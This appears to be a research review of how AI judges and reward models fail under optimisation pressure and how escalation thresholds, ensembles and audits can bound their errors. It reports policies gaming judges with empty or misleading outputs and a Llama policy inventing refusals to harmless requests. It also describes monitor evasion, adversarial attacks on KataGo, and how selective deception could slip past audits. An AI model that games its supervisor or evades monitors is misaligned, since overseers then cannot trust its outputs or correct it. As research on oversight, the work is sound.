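The same researchers tested whether disagreement between two reward models reveals bad outputs. They trained two that differed only in the random order of the training data, and used a larger reward model as the reference for quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary outputs, where disagreement was almost useless as a sign of a bad answer, and −0.70 on outputs found with Adv-RM.

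The search rewarded the policy for outputs on which the two models disagreed, so the high disagreement on the bad outputs it found doesn't show that an uncertainty flag based on disagreement, which would do little on ordinary outputs, would work well on adversarial ones. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad outputs to which all the reward models give high scores. These outputs matter most here because the flag would miss them too, and a success rate of 80% or 100% doesn't measure how common they are. Training against a judge doesn't reward a policy for causing disagreement. If the reward is the average of several models' scores, it is highest for outputs that all of them overrate.

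### Retraining the judge

Adv-RM's main purpose is to improve reward models. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the adversarial outputs to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for about three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, although their peak quality improved only slightly. The process took 672 hours of GPU time instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial outputs were too similar to each other.

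These two rounds of retraining protect against one search method. They may not protect against others, since the image detectors also seemed robust until somebody tried a better starting point. Tripling the number of steps only delays the problem, but the delay is useful if developers can stop training in time.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied a more common form of retraining, in which developers collect new preference labels on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. Over four rounds the reward models became more robust, especially when each one learned from the labels of all earlier rounds. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup they tried. Their reward models had at most 160 million parameters, so the numbers may not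 apply to modern systems. They also cite earlier evidence that reward models are poorly calibrated at high rewards, which is where training pushes the outputs.

### Outputs with no answer in them

Training against an AI judge can produce outputs the judge misrates even when it can see the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this by accident while training a policy against Qwen2.5-72B, which compared each response with a reference answer. The training collapsed. The responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them.

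The researchers then tested ten such empty responses on other judges. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10.4%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time on average, but accepted the most effective response up to about 4% of the time. The researchers also retrained a 7-billion-parameter judge on data that included 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions and labelled as wrong. The retrained judge accepted almost none of the ten responses, even though they had not appeared in its training data.

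A test like this shows that a weakness exists. It doesn't show that a policy would find it. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, separate the two questions. They used language models' own predictions to generate thousands of short, natural-looking strings, and ran three kinds of test:

- **Replacement.** A string takes the place of the whole response. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, more than 90% of the cases that a judge had correctly rejected could be turned into acceptances by at least one string.
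- **Appending.** The string follows a complete wrong solution. The average rate was 58.1% for the most vulnerable judge, 27.5% for another and at most 23% for the rest.
- **Training.** A policy trains against the judge, and nobody gives it any strings.

A small policy was trained on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge, in ten runs with different random seeds. In five of the runs, the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the 8,000 outputs. On easier problems, this happened in three of ten runs. Most of the wrongly accepted outputs contained no text.

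A replacement rate above 90% is a poor estimate of how often a policy in training will fool the judge. Omni-Judge failed the replacement test almost completely on three of the four question sets, yet the small policy never learned to exploit this weakness and no collapse occurred. A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, exploited Qwen3-30B less than the small one did, with between 96 and 191 false acceptances per run. It could solve more of the problems, so it could get more of its reward from correct answers.

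After the researchers retrained Qwen3-30B on the strings, none of the twenty runs collapsed. False acceptances on the harder problems fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, about 0.5% of the outputs.

Like Zhao and colleagues, Li, Wu and Liu count a case whenever the verdict changes from "no" to "yes". Some of the accepted outputs may have been close to the boundary, where an uncertainty flag would have caught them. In training with a yes-or-no reward, a narrow "yes" gets the same reward as a confident one, so the argument about expected scores doesn't apply.

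### Exploitation and deception

The experiments clearly show that the Llama policy learned to exploit the judge. Its outputs don't show that it was lying in the sense that a person would be if they refused to write an essay and invented a rule to justify it. Reinforcement learning can produce these outputs even if the policy has no representation of the judge. At some point the policy happened to write something slightly similar, the judge rewarded it, and training made it more frequent.

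Deliberate deception would also require the model to predict that its supervisor will misjudge a particular output, and to produce the output for that reason. A sign of this would be that the model used misleading outputs only when it couldn't do a task or wanted a bad result accepted, and stopped when it expected a person to check. The Llama policy used its strategy in every output that the researchers read, including a reply to a request for a short essay, which Llama-3.1-8B could have written. None of these training experiments tested whether a policy behaves differently when the judge is absent.

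The evidence on deliberate evasion so far comes mostly from tests in which models were told to attempt it. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that models in the class of GPT-6 Astra could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, based largely on such tests.

The distinction affects what a human check can find. Anyone who read ten of the Llama policy's outputs would notice the problem. Learned exploitation can also be less obvious, as with the arithmetic solutions that went wrong only in the last sum, where a reviewer would have to redo the calculation to find the error. A model that misled its supervisor selectively would be even harder to catch, although it would have to distinguish the outputs its supervisor misrates from the rest. If it submitted such an output only once in 1,000 accepted cases, a person who checked 500 accepted cases at random would have a 61% chance of seeing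 none.

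## Do stronger supervisors, or several at once, remove confident errors?

Using stronger supervisors or several at once helps, but neither removes confident errors. KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, lost to an opponent trained to exploit it, and typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. Adding more supervisors would work very well if they made mistakes independently, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. On a sample of JEV's most confident errors, three other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time.

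### A superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position, and the program searches ahead before it plays. The estimated chance of winning is much like a supervisor's confidence score, because both attach a probability to a judgment.

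Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It began with a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

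The first attacker learned to make KataGo end the game too early, and the researchers blocked this with a fixed rule. The second won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by steering KataGo into building a large ring of stones, a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. It still lost to human amateurs, so it wasn't good at Go in general.

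In the lost games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before it lost the ring. An escalation threshold of 0.9 would have alerted a person too late to save the game. In some games the estimate swung up and down first, which would have triggered an earlier alert. The attacker's network was less confident about the same games, and its estimates changed more slowly.

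More search made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million steps of search per move. That much search takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

### Defending KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions typical of the attack to start a small share of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version using 32 steps of search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 steps.

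Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was this same training on hand-made positions, which the developer had continued. Another was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the latest KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. They then trained new attackers:

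| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, and finding those attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. But the protection didn't extend to variations on those attacks. Most of the successful new attackers still used a ring of stones, with differences in shape and surroundings that hardly matter to a human player. One of them beat the version from the nine rounds in 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train that version.

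That attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps, so retraining and search together protected against it. They protected less well against the longer-trained attacker in the fourth row. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games at 512 steps to the original attacker, which had never played it before. Tseng and colleagues therefore rule out the convolutional network as the cause and suspect self-play training, in which a program only faces opponents that play the way it does.

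### From Go to text

A game of Go has a definite winner, so bad labels or ambiguous questions can't explain these errors. The errors show that a system with superhuman average performance can still be easy to fool, and confident when it is fooled. The attackers could only make legal moves, so, like a model that writes text, they couldn't adjust their input by tiny amounts.

These win rates can't be applied to judges of text, though. If self-play caused KataGo's weakness, a judge trained on a large share of the internet may not have one as serious. The attackers could query KataGo's network throughout their search, while a model in training usually gets one score for each finished output. The attackers also learned from the true result of every game, which is information that a model trained on a judge's score doesn't get.

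The best recent evidence suggests that stronger language models are harder to mislead. Elaborately written wrong answers misled GPT-6 much less than they misled JEV. Li and colleagues also found that the two scored within about two points of each other on chat quality, safety and checking answers against evidence, but JEV fell 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge has to work out the answer. In the experiment with empty responses, the newest judges accepted far fewer of them than Qwen2.5-72B did.

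These comparisons are between products that differ in training and in how they report confidence, as well as in size. They also mostly measure accuracy rather than confidence. On RewardBench, GPT-6 made as many errors as JEV and more of them were confident, so a developer can't assume that a supervisor with fewer weaknesses will be less confident in the errors it still makes.

### Three judges, 10,000 outputs

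A different approach is to give each output to several judges and escalate whenever they disagree. This doesn't depend on any judge doubting itself. Suppose three judges each return "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and each is wrong on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

or 0.0125% of cases. If their errors coincide completely, all three are wrong together on 5%. There are many possibilities in between. The middle row below assumes that all three judges are always wrong on a particular 1% of cases, and that their remaining errors are independent.

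| Out of 10,000 outputs | All right | Disagree, so escalated | All wrong, no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 8,574 | 1,425 | about 1 |
| A shared 1% | about 8,750 | about 1,150 | about 100 |
| Identical errors | 9,500 | 0 | 500 |

A shared blind spot covering one case in a hundred makes unflagged errors about 80 times as common. The judges would still look quite different from one another, with a correlation of only about 0.19 between any two judges' errors.

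### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first tried this idea at scale on reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data from the same starting network, varying only the random seed. They combined the five scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$ for an output in two cautious ways. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score. The other method subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

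$$R = \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_5) - \lambda\, \text{variance}(R_1, \dots, R_5).$$

If four models give an output a reward of 2 and the fifth gives it −1, the worst-case reward is −1, and the penalised reward with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0.68. If all five wrongly give it 2, both methods also give it 2.

Both methods prevented overoptimisation when the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, even though a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. With reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy noticeably worse. The gold judge was another reward model, which may have shared some of the five models' errors.

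In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their scores increasingly diverged as a policy was trained against one of them. Reward models built from the same language model as the one used in training also overrated the policy's outputs, while those built from a different language model gave the outputs clearly lower scores.

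Ensembles of reward models built from different language models therefore worked better, but policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when policies were rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when they were rewarded for quality, and an assistant trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. Later work has often looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layer, and cites a finding that members with more trained parameters of their own resist reward hacking better. This fits the earlier result, since members that share more of the network can differ less in their judgments.

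### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Judges from different companies might be expected to differ more than reward models with different random seeds. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are with a score called CAPA. For each multiple-choice question, it multiplies the probabilities that two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA allows for this:

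$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as accurate as these two. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than that, and 1 is the maximum. For example, if two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions, then $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 \approx 0.65$. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28.

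The researchers compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern. It also found two models from different companies, with no announced connection, that chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Both studies rely largely on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now old, so the trend may have changed since.

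Similarity between a supervisor and the model it supervises also matters. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

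Correlation reduces what a panel of judges is worth. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula on nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report a correlation of 0.21 for ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5, and stronger correlation among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

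All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 cases and were wrong on about 29 of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. The majority was wrong on 280 cases in total. Escalating every disagreement to people would have caught about 90% of those errors, but people would have had to review 68% of the cases. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because "wrong" here means differing from most of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many cases on which the annotators were divided.

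### Repeating JEV's most confident errors

Rao and Callison-Burch had JEV and three inexpensive language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, rate the same material against written criteria, such as the grammar of an essay. They then took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets with graded ratings, 84 in all. The three models repeated JEV's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these cases (96.0%). The researchers estimated that independent errors would have matched 50.3% of the time, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and the same correct rating.

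The ten verdicts that differed could have flagged at most ten of the 84 errors. Stronger judges didn't solve the problem either. The companies' more expensive models repeated 94.8% of JEV's answers, and the original three repeated 97.2% when told to reason harder. Across all of JEV's errors on the graded sets, the models repeated its answer most often when its confidence was highest, so disagreement was least likely to flag the errors that JEV's own confidence hadn't flagged.

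But many of these errors are debatable. On the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other about 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors. On most of the sets, all the judges rated more harshly than people did on average, perhaps because the people followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Such a convention would make four judges wrong together even if they had no deeper similarity. A developer who gives every supervisor the same incomplete instructions would have the same problem.

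### Judges that differ in useful ways

Shared errors weaken majority voting more than they weaken the use of disagreement as a flag. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, and one dissenting judge is enough to raise a flag, so escalating every disagreement would have missed errors on at most 1.6% of the questions. With 15 judges, some of them weak, this rule would probably also have escalated many correct answers.

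Combining judges with different training can improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Decider, a judge from Perplexity that works like JEV. On essays by language learners, Decider matched the human rating 47% of the time, compared with 30% for the best of the three language models. A system that started with Decider and sent uncertain cases to that language model was 17.4 points more accurate than the language model alone. The researchers can't explain why Decider did so well on these essays. On most of the other graded sets, the language models repeated Decider's confident errors far more often than chance would predict.

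Combining JEV with GPT-6 is a more modest example, since the pair was only slightly more accurate than GPT-6 alone. Li and colleagues tried eight inexpensive first judges, and only JEV cut costs by at least 30% while staying within two points of GPT-6 on both test sets. JEV was right on 99.8% of the cases that the other 13 language-model judges all got right, so it rarely made an error that none of them shared.

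Giving a second judge different information may help more than choosing one from a different developer. A judge that runs the code or looks up the cited source can catch errors that rereading would not reveal. None of these studies tested this directly, but it follows from why judges make the same mistakes when they have only the text to go on. However the judges differ, Hossain and colleagues recommend checking which mistakes they share on a small sample with trusted labels before relying on their agreement.

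Such a sample comes from ordinary outputs, and training can change the mix of outputs a policy produces. A policy rewarded only when all its judges approve still gets full reward for outputs that they all wrongly approve. A developer could keep one judge out of training and use it only to check the others, and the reward models built from other language models did detect overrated outputs this way. But a judge kept out of training can still share the error, as GPT-4.1 did with the Llama policy's invented refusals.

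## What error rate can be guaranteed for verdicts the supervisor does not escalate?

With a few hundred labelled cases, a developer can often guarantee, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 5% of a supervisor's accepted verdicts are wrong. But the guarantee covers only outputs from the same source as the labelled cases, and training the supervised model changes that source. Some theoretical guarantees hold for any outputs, but they may require the supervisor to escalate nearly everything. Random audits of accepted verdicts work wherever the outputs came from, although they miss rare failures.

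### Setting the threshold

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adapted a standard statistical test to language-model judges. The developer chooses a target error rate $\alpha$ for accepted verdicts and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails.

1. Collect calibration cases, for which the developer has both the supervisor's verdict and the right one.
2. List some candidate thresholds in advance and start with the strictest.
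3. Count the $n$ calibration cases that the supervisor would accept at this threshold, and the $k$ wrong verdicts among them.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate $R$ that would still give $k$ or fewer errors with probability at least $\delta$:

$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

5. If $R^+$ is at most $\alpha$, go on to the next lower threshold. Stop at the first one that fails, and use the last one that passed.

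Here is an example with 500 calibration cases and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5%:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.90 | 320 | 10 | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| 0.85 | 360 | 10 | 2.8% | 4.7% |

The developer uses a confidence threshold of 0.95, and the supervisor decides 40% of cases. At 0.90, only 3.1% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, but a supervisor with a true error rate of 5% would have more than a one-in-twenty chance of getting a result that good, so 0.90 fails the test. The search stops there and never reaches 0.85, which would have passed.

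The guarantee holds because the search stops at the first failure. If some thresholds on the list have a true error rate above 5%, the search can select one of them only if it passes the strictest such threshold, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

Certifying an error rate of at most 5% requires 59 accepted cases without an error, and certifying 1% requires 299. The 96 labelled pairs used to set the JEV cascade's threshold were enough to certify a rate of about 3% at best.

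Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, object that the method assumes errors become rarer as confidence rises, which they show isn't always true with GPT-4 as the judge. The stopping argument above holds without that assumption if the list of thresholds is fixed beforehand. But a judge that makes many errors at its highest confidence will fail early in the search, and the developer will have to escalate most cases.

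### How well it works

Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot answers, and counted a verdict as right if it matched the human preference. Their system starts with a cheap judge and passes low-confidence cases to stronger ones, ending with GPT-4. They set $\delta$ at 10%, used 500 calibration cases and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

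| How the threshold was chosen | Summaries: runs reaching 90% agreement | Summaries: cases decided | Chatbot answers: runs reaching 85% agreement | Chatbot answers: cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, threshold equal to the target | 42.0% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4 alone, observed error rate just meets the target | 47.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Cascade, upper confidence bound | 90.8% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

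Treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate failed almost every time on the chatbot answers. Using the observed error rate without an upper bound failed about half the time, as expected from an estimate that is equally likely to be too low or too high. Using the upper bound succeeded at the promised 90% rate, with about the same number of escalations.

The guarantee holds whatever confidence score the developer uses, but an unreliable score leads to more escalation. Jung and colleagues improved their score by showing the judge examples of five people's preferences, one person at a time, and averaging the judge's five answers. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

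Badshah and colleagues extended the test to factual questions and to two thresholds, one for the judge's first verdict and one for its verdict after a web search. They tried four judges, two models under judgment and four sets of 2,000 questions. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations. (An average just below the target still leaves room for single runs above it.)

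There is a catch in how they chose the thresholds. The upper bound is valid for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but they searched every pair and kept the one that decided the most cases. Some pairs will look safe by luck, and such a search favours them. The paper also gives a corrected version, which divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. With 1,000 calibration cases there can be a million pairs, and certifying a 5% error rate then takes 328 accepted cases without an error instead of 59. The next table shows how many cases Qwen3-8B could decide when judging answers from the same model:

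| Target error rate | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, corrected | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| 15% | 91% | 64% | 49% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 93% | 74% | 30% |

Badshah and colleagues point out that the correction is very cautious, because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same cases, so the true figures lie between the columns. Even in the optimistic columns, a small judge can't guarantee an error rate of 5% on hard questions without escalating almost every case. A better confidence score helps a lot. When the researchers trained an add-on to the judge to predict whether its verdict was right, the share of HotpotQA cases it could decide without escalating, at a 10% target error rate, rose from 4% to 44%.

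These guarantees also depend on the accuracy of the labels. Most of the labels in this study came from a 7-billion-parameter model that compared each answer with reference answers, so strictly speaking the study bounds disagreement with that model.

### What training does to the guarantee

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and all future cases are independent draws from one source. A slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, means that if somebody shuffled the two sets together, nothing about the cases would show which set each came from.

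Ordinary changes after calibration don't always push the error rate above the target. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others, and more than 90% of runs still met the target. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, the results had changed a great deal, but the old thresholds still kept the average error rate below the target.

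Neither change was related to the judge's weaknesses, though, and neither proof covers it. Badshah and colleagues state that a new task, judge or model under judgment requires recalibration. On one set of questions, a judge could decide 88% of a small model's answers at a 10% target, but only 7% of a larger model's answers after recalibration.

Selection by the supervisor's own scores is worse, because it favours the supervisor's errors. How much worse depends on how strong the selection is. Let $s$ be the share of a model's outputs that the supervisor would wrongly accept. If a program picks one of $m$ candidate answers, it can only pick a wrongly accepted one if there is at least one among the $m$, so the share after selection is at most

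$$m \times s.$$

If calibration certifies that $s$ is at most 1%, picking the best of four candidates can't raise it above 4%. With ten, the limit is 10%, and the earlier selection example came to 9.6%. So a developer who chooses among only a few candidates still has a guarantee, though a weaker one, without any new labels.

The limit for reinforcement learning is much looser. For rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier formula for a policy with a drift penalty $\beta$ allows an output's probability to grow by a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a certified error rate of 1% gives no useful bound on the policy's error rate after training.

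A supervised model that can predict which outputs will clear the threshold breaks the assumption even without further training, because calibration doesn't limit how often the model submits outputs the supervisor misjudges.

### Recalibrating on fresh outputs

If the developer stops training, draws a new random sample of outputs from the current policy and labels it, the guarantee holds again for that policy. The developer should draw the sample after the policy has produced the outputs, so that the policy can't behave differently on the cases people will check.

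Each round needs new labels. For a 1% target, the developer has to label at least 299 accepted cases and find no errors. If each of ten rounds has a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one guarantee fails could be as high as 50%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer needs a failure chance of $\delta = 0.005$ in each round, which raises the minimum from 299 cases to 528.

Recalibration can also show that no threshold meets the target error rate. If training has filled the top of the confidence range with errors, even the strictest threshold will fail, and the developer will have to escalate every verdict or replace the supervisor. Either is still much better than continuing with the old threshold. Any guarantee from recalibration holds only until training resumes.

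### Guarantees for arbitrary outputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption about future cases. A learner trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything about $h$ then takes $n$ new examples and replaces any number of them with anything. The learner sees the resulting examples without labels and decides which to classify and which to abstain on.

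The Rejectron algorithm searches for a rival classifier that agrees with $h$ on all training examples but disagrees with it on many new examples. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then looks for another rival, and stops when no rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new examples.

This works because the true rule is itself a possible rival. $h$ got every training example right, so the true rule agrees with it there. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new examples, the algorithm would have found a rival and continued. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, so it will rarely abstain on an unaltered new example from the same source.

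With probability at least $1 - \delta$, wrong answers and needless abstentions on untouched examples each make up at most this share of the new examples:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible way. Rules that add up nine weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff have $d = 10$. For these rules, $\varepsilon$ is 17% with 10,000 labelled examples and 10,000 new ones, and 2% with a million of each. For a neural network with billions of weights, $d$ is so large that the formula gives no useful guarantee.

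The theorem limits the total abstention rate to at most $\varepsilon$ plus the share of examples the attacker replaces, which is no useful limit when the attacker replaces all of them. If training has changed every output of the supervised model, the supervisor may escalate every case and still satisfy the theorem. An attacker can't get many errors accepted, but can use up the reviewers' time.

The theorem also requires that the true rule be one of the permitted classifiers and not change. If the best permitted classifier is wrong on 2% of cases, no method can guarantee in general that errors and needless abstentions are both below 5%. This is a serious limit for judging essays or proposed actions, where people disagree about the right verdict.

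Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, improved the bound by giving each abstention a fixed cost $c$ and each error a cost of 1. The average cost per case is then at most

$$c \times (\text{share replaced}) + \frac{2d\log_2 2n + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $d = 10$ and 10,000 examples, the last term is 2.9%. If an attacker replaces a tenth of the cases and an abstention counts a tenth as much as an error, the total is 3.9%, which also bounds the error rate. But the bound still depends on $d$, and the penalty for abstaining grows with the share of cases the attacker replaces.

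Both methods are also hard to compute, because they repeatedly need the best-fitting classifier of a given type, and finding it is intractable even for some very simple types. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for several basic types, such as rules with a single flat boundary. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that such efficient algorithms require some assumption about the training data, unless a long-standing open problem has an unexpectedly easy solution. It also shows that rejecting a whole batch as unfamiliar is, in general, no easier than picking out the unfamiliar cases one by one. For rules with a flat boundary, the difficulty goes away if the learner can request the correct label of any input it chooses. For a supervisor,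 that would mean having people label cases picked to expose its mistakes.

### Looking at a whole batch

One idea from this theory is usable without the theorem, namely that a set of outputs can look suspicious when no single output does. A confidence score normally depends on one output at a time, so it can miss this.

Goldwasser and colleagues found one misclassified picture for each of eight handwritten letters and added 3,000 copies of each to the test set, changing one pixel slightly in every copy. SelectiveNet, which evaluates each picture separately, rejected 24% of the mixed set and 21% of ordinary letters, so the copies barely changed its rejection rate. The researchers did well with a much simpler check, training a classifier to tell the training pictures from the test pictures and abstaining on those that clearly belonged to the test set.

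A similar comparison between last month's outputs and this month's, which needs no labels, would probably have exposed the Llama policy that answered harmless requests with invented refusals. But the comparison can't distinguish an improved answer from a misleading one, since both are new, and it would miss a model that used a bad output only occasionally, because those outputs wouldn't form a cluster.

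### Small changes only

Conformal methods, which calibrate a score on held-out cases much as the threshold test does, can allow for limited tampering by adding a safety margin. Suppose a certificate shows that no permitted change to an output can move the supervisor's probability for any verdict by more than 0.03. At a threshold of 0.93, the supervisor can then wrongly accept a changed output only if it would have wrongly accepted the original at 0.90. The share of changed outputs wrongly accepted at 0.93 is therefore no higher than the share certified for the originals at 0.90.

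*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) proves error bounds when an attacker alters both training and test examples within set limits, again for a learner that sees the unlabelled test set. These limits, like those in the certificates for images, are hard to define for text.

### Auditing accepted verdicts at random

A developer can also have people review a random sample of accepted verdicts, regardless of their confidence scores. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. If reviewers find none, the developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. One error in the sample raises the bound to about 1.6%.

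In the running example of 8,000 accepted and 2,000 escalated verdicts, 300 audits would add 15% to the reviewers' work. The resulting error bound doesn't require the cases to be exchangeable with earlier ones, or the supervisor to be uncertain when it is wrong. It holds even if the supervised model chose every output to mislead the supervisor, as long as the model can't predict which cases people will check. The bound covers only the batch from which the audited cases were drawn, so each new batch needs its own audits.

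Audits are weak against rare failures. The table gives the chance of finding at least one error:

| True error rate | 300 audits | 3,000 audits | 30,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

A 1% error bound may be good enough for grading essays. For an agent that takes a million actions, it allows 10,000 wrong approvals, and a single one might lead to serious damage before anyone audits it.

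The developer can also use the audited cases to recalibrate the threshold. They are a random sample of the verdicts above the current threshold, so they are enough to test a stricter one. To test a looser threshold, the developer can add a random sample of the escalated cases, which people have already labelled.

This arithmetic assumes that the auditors can tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. If they notice only half of the errors, 300 clean audits show an error rate below 2%, not 1%. The half they miss will probably not be random, because some errors are much harder to spot than others. If developers retrain the model whenever an audit finds a problem, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that the auditors can't see, and more audits by the same people won't find them.
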